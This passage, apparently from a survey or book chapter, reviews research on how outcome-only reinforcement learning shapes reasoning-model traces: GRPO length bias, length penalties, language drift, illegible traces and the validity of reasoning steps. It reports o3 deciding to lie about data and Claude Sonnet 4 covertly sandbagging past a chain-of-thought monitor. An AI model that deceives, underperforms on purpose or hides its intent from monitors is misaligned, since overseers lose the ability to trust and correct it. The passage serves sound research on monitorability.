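DeepSeek interpreted the growth in response length as the model learning to solve problems by thinking for longer. This is plausible for problems that need a long calculation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the growth may instead come from a bias in GRPO, the training algorithm.

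In their statement of GRPO, the update averages over the tokens of each attempt. Leaving aside the clipping of large steps, the update for a group of $G$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t}),$$

where $o_i$ is the whole of attempt $i$, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens and $A_i$ is its advantage. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If it is 100 tokens long, each token gets a penalty of 0.01. If it is 1,000 tokens long, each token gets only 0.001. Long wrong answers therefore get off lightly. For right answers the division works the other way, and short ones get the larger boost per token.

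Dividing by length has the same effect as running the plain policy gradient with a reward of $A_i/|o_i|$. That reward favors very short right answers and very long wrong ones. The two pressures cancel on average if length is unrelated to success, but not when the text so far gives some indication of whether the attempt will succeed.

Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, so that right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. If an attempt has only a 10% chance of success after 500 tokens, its expected advantage is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.4. Dividing by length gives −0.0008 per token if the model stops there, but −0.0002 if it continues to 2,000 tokens. Training therefore favours continuing, even if the extra text does not improve the chance of success. With a 90% chance of success, the signs flip and training favours stopping. The bias should therefore mostly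 lengthen wrong answers, because it adds text to attempts that were already likely to fail.

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It removes the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation. The second division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH questions with each version, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew under both versions while the reward was rising, but only under GRPO did they keep growing after the reward had begun to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers with no loss of accuracy.

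Other work supports the diagnosis. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two versions of a simpler training method and finds longer outputs when the model trains on wrong answers as well as right ones. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although the formula for PPO, an older algorithm, contains no such division. Many apparent replications of R1-Zero's growing traces could therefore share the flaw. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, teaches the correction as one of three named repairs to GRPO. The correction matters less for some other findings. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected algorithm to repeat a comparison of training on right and wrong answers, and the trends in accuracy stayed the same.

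It is unclear how much the bias lengthened R1-Zero's responses. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, though the code may differ. DeepSeek points to another difference between PPO and GRPO. PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token, so longer responses can build up a larger total penalty, which may stop responses from growing. GRPO avoids this by applying the penalty separately from the reward. Some of the growth is probably useful, since responses also grew under Dr. GRPO while accuracy was improving.

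DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, showed signs of the "aha moment" before any reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH questions, its responses already included "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. A monitor who reads "let me check that" in a trace should therefore look for the check itself, because the phrase may be only a habit that training has amplified.

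### Length penalties

Long traces take more compute, make users wait, and cost more for customers who pay by the token. DeepSeek lists excessive reasoning on simple questions among R1's shortcomings. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to add a length penalty, for example by changing the reward from $R(y)$ to $R(y)-\lambda|z|$, where $|z|$ is the length of the trace and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. This reward is no longer strictly outcome-only, but it still doesn't depend on the trace's content.

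As shown earlier, training favours a token according to how much it raises the chance of success. With a length penalty, training is likely to favour extra words only if they raise that chance enough to outweigh the penalty. The model may therefore drop connectives, restatements of the problem and explanations that help only a reader. It may also drop a remark such as "the key gives 12, use that" if it would copy the answer from the key anyway.

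A small penalty per token can be enough to change the style. In the earlier two-style calculation, clipped notes replaced plain English because they succeeded five percentage points more often. If the two styles were equally accurate, but plain English took 1,000 tokens and notes took 500, a penalty of 0.0001 per token would give the notes the same 0.05 advantage in reward.

The penalty can also become much stronger than the developer intended. *EFRame* (2025) notes that when every attempt in a group is right, or every attempt is wrong, accuracy no longer distinguishes them, so length determines which ones are reinforced. Suppose all four attempts at a question are wrong and the two shorter ones receive a bonus of 0.01. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.005, so GRPO's usual scaling gives the shorter attempts an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. These are the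 same advantages they would get if the shorter attempts were right and the longer ones wrong. Training then reinforces short wrong answers, and when all four attempts are right, it discourages the longer ones, however clear they are.

Researchers have measured how length rewards affect accuracy, but there is little direct evidence about how they affect legibility. *RPO* (2026), for example, tests a method for speeding up reinforcement learning on two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training them to imitate its outputs. With a length-aware reward, both models reached higher average accuracy than with GRPO. Without that reward, the method sometimes lost accuracy. Such results give developers good reason to use a length reward, but they don't show whether people can still follow the traces.

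Cutting repetition can make a trace easier to read, but a short, readable trace can still leave out something important. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility from *coverage*, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. A length penalty could reduce coverage while leaving every sentence clear, which is one reason to worry about it, given that longer traces tend to be easier to monitor. The missing experiment is to train the same model with and without the penalty, match the two versions for accuracy, and give both sets of traces to the same readers.

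### Making R1 readable

DeepSeek tried to fix the readability of R1-Zero's traces when it trained R1. It collected R1-Zero traces that had correct answers and a readable format, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, translating any that mixed languages, and people checked the results. The new model first learned to imitate these examples. In the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

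$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}.$$

If a trace for an English question has 200 English words and 50 Chinese ones, it earns 0.8. The measure is crude, since a string of random English words would earn 1.

DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward by training a distilled model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated over training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse. *DeepSeek-R1* says in general terms that consistent language lowered R1's performance, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* repeats the claim, but the evidence for it is a slight loss in coding performance by a much smaller model.

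Scores from the stages of R1's own training are harder to interpret, because the stages differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of readability. After the model had learned to imitate the rewritten traces, it scored 59.0% on AIME, far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes this to the small dataset. The score rose to 74.0% after reinforcement learning with the language reward, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and R1-Zero scored 75.8%. Even so, R1 shows that a model trained for readable traces could match R1-Zero at competition mathematics.

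DeepSeek also chose the voice of R1's reasoning traces. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often because DeepSeek thought users would find a first-person train of thought more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It also says that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering, which matters to anyone reading the traces for signs of what the model is doing.

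### Language drift before reasoning models

Researchers had seen similar changes in dialogue agents years earlier. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate over how to divide a set of books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiations, then trained on a reward for the value of the deal they obtained. When both agents trained on the reward, their messages diverged from human language. To prevent this, the researchers froze one agent after the imitation stage, so that the other had to negotiate with a partner trained only on human dialogues. They also mixed further training on human dialogues into the reinforcement learning.

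Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied a closer parallel in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. The English was an unscored middle step, like a reasoning trace. With this reward alone, the German translations improved while the English deteriorated. The researchers tried two constraints on the English, which worked best together. One rewarded sentences to which a language model assigned high probability, which protects grammar but doesn't stop a fluent sentence from meaning the wrong thing. The other required the English to match a picture of the scene, which ties the words to their meanings.

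By that standard, DeepSeek's fix for R1 was partial. The language-consistency reward checks which language the words are in, and a KL penalty favours wording to which the earlier model would have given a high probability. Neither directly checks that words still mean what a reader takes them to mean.

Comparisons with the older agents could overstate or understate how easily a modern model's language changes. The agents were small networks trained on far less human language, so their English was probably easier to disturb. But the translators were two separate networks, and each had to adapt when the other changed. A reasoning model writes and reads its trace with the same weights, so one update can change both how it uses a word and how it interprets that word.

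### Odd wording in later models

In September 2025 the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI released reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 model. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes one in which the model writes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" as it decides to lie about scientific data. Some words were very common in the traces, including "overshadow", which appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. It was more frequent when the model answered science questions than in tests for deceptive behaviour.

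Researchers who worked on the o3 traces say that certain words took on new meanings during the training that built up the model's capabilities, and that the model used them as useful shorthand, even though outsiders found them opaque. If they are right, a monitor who took these words in their dictionary sense would misunderstand the trace, even if every sentence looked like English.

Others think much of the odd text is a useless by-product of training. Training can reinforce words that appeared in successful attempts without contributing to them, and an unstable run can leave a model that sometimes produces nonsense. The long loops in o3's traces, where it repeats the same few words, may also be a by-product. The researchers who argue for drifting meanings now attribute these loops mostly to later safety training, in which o3 learned to imitate example traces. If they are right, outcome-only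 reward isn't the main cause of the loops, which are the strangest part of o3's output.

A third possibility is that the problem lies with the reader, or with the software between the model and the reader. The best-documented case concerns *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, discussed earlier, which reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often lapsed into nonsense. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, repeated the R1 experiment with the same code and questions but a different hosting company. Each run took three responses to each of 100 GPQA questions, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the traces were.

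| R1 on GPQA questions | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace scored above 5 on the new host, whereas the original study reported scores above 7 for 29.4% of traces. The gap in accuracy was largest on the questions where the original traces had been worst. Where those traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the new host. The most likely explanation is that the original host was running R1 badly.

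The original study's author found this convincing. He accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. He added that the automatic grader had sometimes given bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Even the three worst traces on the new host fit that description, since the grader's comments cited repetition, convoluted chemical names and notation for molecules that a non-chemist might not know.

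The problems with the R1 scores don't invalidate the whole original study. Its author still thinks the tests of whether models use illegible text have some value, and he suspects, without much confidence, that the results for Qwen models such as QwQ depend less on the host. Illegible text might help a model more than stopping early would, but less than readable reasoning would. When the study sampled many responses to the same questions, it found almost no overall relation between legibility and correctness. But the test in which accuracy fell 53% after cutting off the illegible text needs repeating on a host where the model has been shown to perform normally.

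The study had also given R1-Zero an illegibility score of 4.59, barely worse than R1's 4.30. Because R1's score is in doubt, this small difference doesn't establish that DeepSeek's work on readability achieved almost nothing.

Legibility also depends on who is reading. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* defines it by whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's trace. This matters because developers may use cheap models as monitors. A specialist might follow a trace full of chemical notation that neither a small model nor a lay reader could understand.

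Researchers can partly separate the three explanations by editing traces. If they replace an odd passage with a plain paraphrase and the model still answers correctly, the model did not need that particular wording. If deleting the passage makes no difference either, it was probably residue. If the model does worse with every paraphrase people can write, the passage probably carried something readers had missed.

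### Hidden and visible reasoning

Reasoning models usually produce two kinds of text, a hidden trace and a visible answer that may include its own explanation. According to *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the trace is typically conversational, as the model tries an answer, corrects itself and explores alternatives, while the visible answer sets out a tidier solution step by step.

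*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (2026) measures the difference between hidden and visible reasoning in six open-source and proprietary models. The recurring differences are in talk about how to construct the response, a self-talk register, checking, backtracking, and signposts that mark the structure. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell hidden from visible reasoning more than 90% of the time. The difference was larger on harder datasets and when the reasoning changed the final answer. Classifiers trained on other companies' models worked poorly on Anthropic's Claude models, so the differences partly depend on the model family.

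The study also tested whether models could conceal misbehaviour from a monitor they knew about. In experiments on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded covertly 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible output and 8% of the time when it reasoned in its hidden trace. It succeeded more often in visible output because it left out explicit statements of intent there. An outside investigator who can see only visible reasoning therefore can't assume that the hidden trace would look equally innocent, or that a monitor that fails on one would fail on the other.

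The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it uses two kinds of text from finished models that had each been through several stages of training. Developers often leave the trace unscored and train the visible answer to please people, which could produce the gap, but so could other causes. Human annotators wrote R1's conversational, first-person style into the examples it learned from, so a classifier that picks out R1's traces by their self-talk may be detecting the annotators' work. The two kinds of text also serve different purposes and could differ for that reason alone, as a person's rough notes differ from their finished report.

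To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would need copies of one model saved before and after outcome-only training. They would give both copies the same questions and prompts and measure how much each feature changed in the hidden and visible text. Comparing these changes with those in a control model trained by imitation for the same length of time would show which ones come with any further training.

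### Why Claude's traces read as ordinary English

In the original legibility study, Claude models wrote notably more legible traces than R1, R1-Zero and QwQ. The comparison with R1 is unreliable, but people who read many traces agree that Claude's look much more like ordinary English than o3's, though they disagree about why.

Researchers on one side say that Anthropic's training has put pressure on the traces. For some models, Anthropic accidentally gave the scorer that set the reward access to the traces, and a new model can pick up readable habits from training on earlier models' traces. These researchers expect the meanings of words to drift under outcome-only reward unless something prevents it. They take R1-Zero as an example of what happens without countermeasures, and they suspect that training also put some pressure on the traces of OpenAI's more readable GPT-5 models. When a trace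 is in clear, polite English, they ask what the developer trained on besides final answers.

Others reply that o3 is the exception. Traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models also read much like ordinary English, and some of those models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, legibility depends on details such as the text a model is trained on just before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues' small models give this some support, since changing the pretraining data was enough to make the same kind of training produce a different style.

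The sceptics also complain that the first view is hard to test, because its supporters can count strange traces as evidence of drift and attribute clear ones to a countermeasure by the developer. Companies seldom disclose enough about their training to rule out such a countermeasure. Pressure on a trace also doesn't always make it clearer, as o3's apparent reaction to its safety training shows. Supporters of the first view answer that training a model to imitate example traces is a different kind of pressure from rewarding it for how its traces look, so the o3 case is weak evidence about Claude.

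Neither side claims that reinforcement learning must produce a new language, and both think developers could prevent much of the strangeness. They disagree about what happens when developers don't try. The most direct evidence is Sullivan and Koller's comparison of outcome-only training with imitation, which found a loss of legibility in two small models and almost none in a third. That makes some drift plausible as a default, but not inevitable. Claude's readable traces are weak evidence for either side, because outsiders don't know how much of that English comes from Anthropic's training.

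## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and whether its steps are valid

A model may determine its answer before it writes out any reasoning, and the steps it then writes may be wrong. Researchers test for these two problems separately. They cut the written reasoning short and see whether the answer changes, which tests whether the answer depends on it, and they check each step for validity.

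### Measuring dependence

The most detailed experiment on dependence comes from Yu and colleagues, who presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. They use two scores.

The first is causal importance. Take a trace of $T$ tokens, cut it off after $k$ of them, and force the model to answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it gives the answer it originally gave, and $p_T$ the same probability after the full trace. Then

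$$\text{causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T),\qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q)=H\!\Big(\frac{p+q}{2}\Big)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The quantity JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and, measured in bits, reaches 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

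Suppose we cut a trace at four points, the last being its end, and the answer has probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The divergences from the final 0.9 are 0.531, 0.531, 0.147 and 0, which average about 0.30 bits. If the probability is 0.9 at every cut, the score is zero, because the model would have given the same answer without the rest of the trace. (Yu and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithms. With natural logarithms the first trace would score 0.21.)

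A low score has more than one possible cause. If the probabilities were 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the average would be only 0.13 bits, even though the model needed its opening lines. A model that works out the answer quickly and then checks it at length will therefore score lower than one that reaches the answer in its last line.

Yu and colleagues' other score, sufficiency, measures whether a reader can reach the answer by following the trace. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains. GPT-4o-mini tries once with the question and once without it, and the trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. In the face-mask problem, "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, and 6 × 2 for two days" would probably pass, while "multiply the daily number by the number of days" would fail. Because a trace can pass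 with steps missing, a low score is more informative than a high one.

A model can score high on one measure and low on the other. It might write a valid solution that has no effect on an answer it already had, or it might depend heavily on notes too vague for anyone else to use. Neither score can show whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer, such as a planted hint.

### Forty puzzles

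Yu and colleagues took 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 types of puzzle that a program can score. They chose ones that their main model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, could solve sometimes but not always, including geometry, matrix manipulation, ciphers and small sudokus. For each task, they trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples, rewarding only the answer and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

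Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks. Changes in accuracy were correlated with changes in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57) but had no clear relation to changes in causal importance (0.17, which could easily be due to chance).

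Causal importance held steady or rose on 21 tasks and sufficiency did on 23, so these numbers don't amount to a general decline. Small changes on a single task could also be noise. But the experiment does show that a model can get better at a task by training on answers without making better use of its written reasoning.

The difference is visible in the traces. On geometry problems, the trained model computed slopes, wrote out the equations of lines and found where they crossed. On matrix problems, it listed the operations it was supposed to perform, then gave an answer without showing any intermediate matrices. On mini sudoku, it wrote that it would "deduce the missing numbers" but showed no deductions. The most extreme case was Llama 3.2-3B, one of three other models that Yu and colleagues tested. On a number-placement puzzle called futoshiki, its whole trace ended up as the words "reasoning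 process here", copied from the prompt's description of the format.

Tasks with high scores before training tended to have high scores afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, longer traces tended to have higher causal importance (a correlation of 0.7) and higher sufficiency (0.59). GRPO's division by length affects how long traces become, so Yu and colleagues repeated five tasks with Dr. GRPO, which corrects this bias. The traces were about as uninformative as before, so the bias is probably not what makes them uninformative.

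### Training without a trace

If a model's answers don't depend on its written reasoning, the model should learn just as well without writing any. Yu and colleagues tested this by training a second set of models the same way, except that these had to answer immediately after the question.

On tasks where the original models had ended with both scores below 0.15, the models that wrote traces finished 5.3 percentage points less accurate on average than those that answered directly. On tasks where at least one score was high, the models that wrote traces finished 18 points more accurate.

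This control makes the low scores much more convincing. Long stretches of checking at the end of a trace could have lowered causal importance on their own, but a model that was using its opening lines should have lost accuracy when it could no longer write them. The result also fits the earlier policy-gradient argument. When a trace doesn't affect the answer, the reward doesn't consistently favor any way of writing it, so the trace can shrink to formulaic text.

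The control shows only that the reasoning these models had learned to write was useless for these tasks. Other written reasoning might still help. Training can only reinforce what a model writes, so a small model that has never written out a matrix operation step by step can't learn that doing so helps.

### Examples first, or a second reward

Yu and colleagues tested that explanation on eight of the tasks with scores near zero. They had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write out solutions as if teaching a student. Before starting reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the separate final answers. The scores below are approximate and come from the end of reinforcement learning.

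| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples made a clear difference. With enough examples, accuracy also improved, reaching about 50–63%, compared with around 30% for the model without examples. So written reasoning could help on these tasks, and the same outcome-only reward that had let the traces deteriorate now made them more useful. However, someone has to supply good traces. A developer training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to copy from, though people could write the examples, as DeepSeek's annotators did for R1.

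Yu and colleagues' other remedy, which needs no examples, adds one of the two scores to the reward for a correct answer, with equal weight. Training on either score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome-only reward. Three further runs with a causal-importance reward confirmed that final accuracy was similar, although the outcome-only model learned faster at the start. They couldn't afford repeat runs for the sufficiency reward, which uses a commercial model to read every trace.

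A model could score well on sufficiency just by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces with any paraphrase of the question removed. The gains remained. But the added reward gives the model no new information about how to solve a problem, so it did not reliably help when the model started with almost no correct answers. It also made the language of the traces less varied than the worked examples had. Rewarding sufficiency also requires scoring the trace, which removes the main reason to expect the trace to be candid.

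Neither remedy checks whether the steps are right. One jointly trained model, asked to count the ones in a binary number, wrote out a string containing eight ones and gave the count as 16.

### A wrong derivation of 4.5

Yu and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the hardest level of the MATH problems, with the ordinary outcome-only reward. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The gain in accuracy was 45 points, so the 50-point threshold from the puzzles is only a rough guide. Yu and colleagues attribute these improvements to the difficulty of the problems, which the model apparently couldn't learn to solve without better intermediate reasoning.

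One published trace from the end of this training is for a problem that asks for the area of the region where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le-|x|+3$. The trace works through the inequalities in detail, describes the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The region is actually a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), which happens to have the same area.

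A reader could recover the answer from this trace, and the model may well have needed it, but as mathematics it is wrong.

### Checking every step by program

It is hard to say how common such traces are, because a human or another model has to check ordinary prose, and both make mistakes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using iGSM, a set of artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check exactly.

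In a typical problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs a marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The trace defines one quantity per sentence: 18 ilea per manatee, 21 manatees per marsh, 21 glands per manatee, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh.

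The program checks that every name is defined before the trace uses it, that every step uses exactly the quantities specified in the problem, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the requested quantity. For example, a trace would fail if it computed the organs per manatee by adding the number of *manatees*, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea. It would fail even though the result would be correct, since there are as many glands as manatees.

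Puduppully and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations, always with valid traces. They then tested the models on longer problems.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces that accompanied correct answers were well formed and had no arithmetic errors. Someone would have to compare these traces with the problem to see that they were invalid. Most of the others did not follow the required format, which would be easy to notice.

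The 31.6% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary mathematics. With only 23 possible values, a wrong quantity often equals the right one by chance, and multiplying by zero removes the effect of any earlier mistake. These two effects explain most of the well-formed failures at 23 operations. The rise with difficulty is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the setup, because it appeared in a model trained only on valid traces, with no incentive to hide anything, and doubling the length of training hardly changed it.

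On the longest problems in this study, nearly a third of the attempts that would have earned full marks under an outcome-only reward contained an invalid trace. The study didn't use reinforcement learning, so it can't show how such a reward affects validity.

### Training on damaged traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately damaged traces. Some models learned from traces that belonged to other problems. For others, the researchers scrambled all the words and symbols in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest intact. None of these models produced a trace that passed the check.

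| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

Models trained on traces from other problems scored 82%, slightly below models trained with no trace. Most of the test problems in that column are short, and a model can evidently solve them in its activations while writing something irrelevant. Both kinds of model did badly on problems with 15 operations, and at 23 operations they barely beat the roughly 15% a model would score by always answering zero.

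With 30% of the sentences in its traces scrambled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces, so it clearly relied on its traces even though they were invalid. The scrambled block still contains the names and numbers the model needs, and the sentences after it are in order. "Invalid" therefore covers traces in which much of the working is sound, as well as traces unrelated to the problem.

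Earlier researchers had taken the absence of unnecessary steps in iGSM traces as evidence that models plan which quantities to compute. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not, and the share of its traces without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40% on 15-operation problems. When they kept the text of a problem and changed only the question, the normally trained model sometimes still computed quantities that only the original question required. The absence of unnecessary steps may therefore come from imitating the training examples rather than from planning.

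### The case that outcome rewards favour valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers improves the validity of the reasoning, although the evidence above might suggest no effect or a bad one. They offer a proof.

Let $p$ be the share of attempts at a question that have a valid trace. Let $a$ be the chance of a correct answer after a valid trace and $b$ the chance after an invalid one. The average reward is $pa+(1-p)b$, so before GRPO's usual scaling the average advantages are

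$$\text{valid: }(1-p)(a-b),\qquad \text{invalid: }-p(a-b).$$

If $a$ is greater than $b$, training makes valid traces more likely and invalid ones less likely. Wen and colleagues call the assumption that $a > b$ logical coherence. It is a mild assumption, since valid reasoning should lead to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning.

Suppose that 20% of traces are valid, and that valid traces lead to a correct answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 30%. Overall accuracy is then 42%, so valid traces have an average advantage of +0.48 and invalid ones −0.12. But 57% of correct answers still follow invalid traces, because invalid traces are four times as common. Most correct answers can therefore follow flawed reasoning even while training is steadily making such reasoning less common.

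The proof also shows that the push disappears if the model can answer from its activations whatever it writes, because then $a$ equals $b$ and both advantages are zero. This is roughly the case in Yu and colleagues' matrix and sudoku tasks, so their results don't contradict the theorem.

Wen and colleagues also conclude that the share of valid traces must keep rising. This step is weaker, because a model directly controls only its approach, not whether the resulting trace is valid. For example, half of a model's attempts might be careful derivations, and half might use a shortcut that is never valid but gives the right answer 70% of the time. If half of the careful attempts contain no mistakes and always succeed, and the other half contain a mistake and succeed 10% of the time, the careful approach succeeds 55% of the time overall. Valid traces then succeed 100% of the time and invalid ones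 50%, so the assumption holds. But training that could only shift the balance between the two approaches would favour the shortcut, because it succeeds more often, and valid traces would become rarer. The result would reverse if practice raised the share of careful attempts without mistakes above two thirds.

Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning, for instance when a bias from pretraining happens to produce the right answer. They also limit the guarantee to the questions used in training.

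### What their experiments found

Their experiments address the finding that base models catch up with trained ones when each gets many attempts at a question. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were lucky. This is plausible on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In one of their examples, the base model assumes that a rhombus is a square, puts the figure's centre in the wrong place, and still gets the correct answer, 480.

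Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and the trace was valid. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each trace three times. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with an outcome reward stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could already solve with valid reasoning within a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics questions. Wen and colleagues attributed this to the training data, which consisted only of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

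They also repeated the training and tracked the model's reasoning throughout. Among correct answers, the share with valid reasoning began to rise within the first few training steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy improved faster than validity did.

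The judge is the main weakness. Asking the same model three times removes random errors but not consistent ones. Its prompt also counted missing steps as errors, so some of the measured gain could come from traces that are more complete but no more correct. Wen and colleagues checked a number of difficult cases by hand and found the judge fairly reliable. Even allowing for some error, the result is the best evidence that training on answers alone can improve the reasoning, and it comes from a much larger model than the other studies in this section used.

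### Metric, size and task

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Wen and colleagues test whether the steps are correct, while Yu and colleagues test whether the model uses the steps and whether a reader can use them. Written reasoning could become more valid during training even as the answer depended on it less.

Even studies of validity can disagree because they measure it differently. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO and an outcome reward, and found that its traces contained fewer errors afterwards. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used the same model, problems and algorithm and found that the share of valid traces fell from 56% to 40%.

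The first of these studies automatically counted a trace as incoherent if its answer was wrong. The base model therefore scored 0% on questions that only the trained model got right, so the trained model's 85% on those questions is weak evidence that its reasoning improved. The trained model's traces were still more coherent on questions that both models got right, which is a fairer comparison. But the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time. Samineni and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of local errors doesn't make a solution valid.

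The fall that Palandye and colleagues report is no firmer. They checked 45 questions, so it amounts to about seven traces and could be chance. But their other results are a warning about process supervision. Rewarding the model only for steps that matched a reference solution gave the highest accuracy, 63.7% against 53.8% for the outcome-only reward, but its traces became long and often contradicted themselves, and only 22% were valid. When the reward was weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the answer, 60% of traces were valid.

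Model size doesn't fully explain the differences in results. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter model generally became easier to verify, which fits the good results from Wen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model. But size can't explain why the 3-billion-parameter model's traces deteriorated on many puzzles and improved on hard mathematics, with the same reward and the same kind of training.

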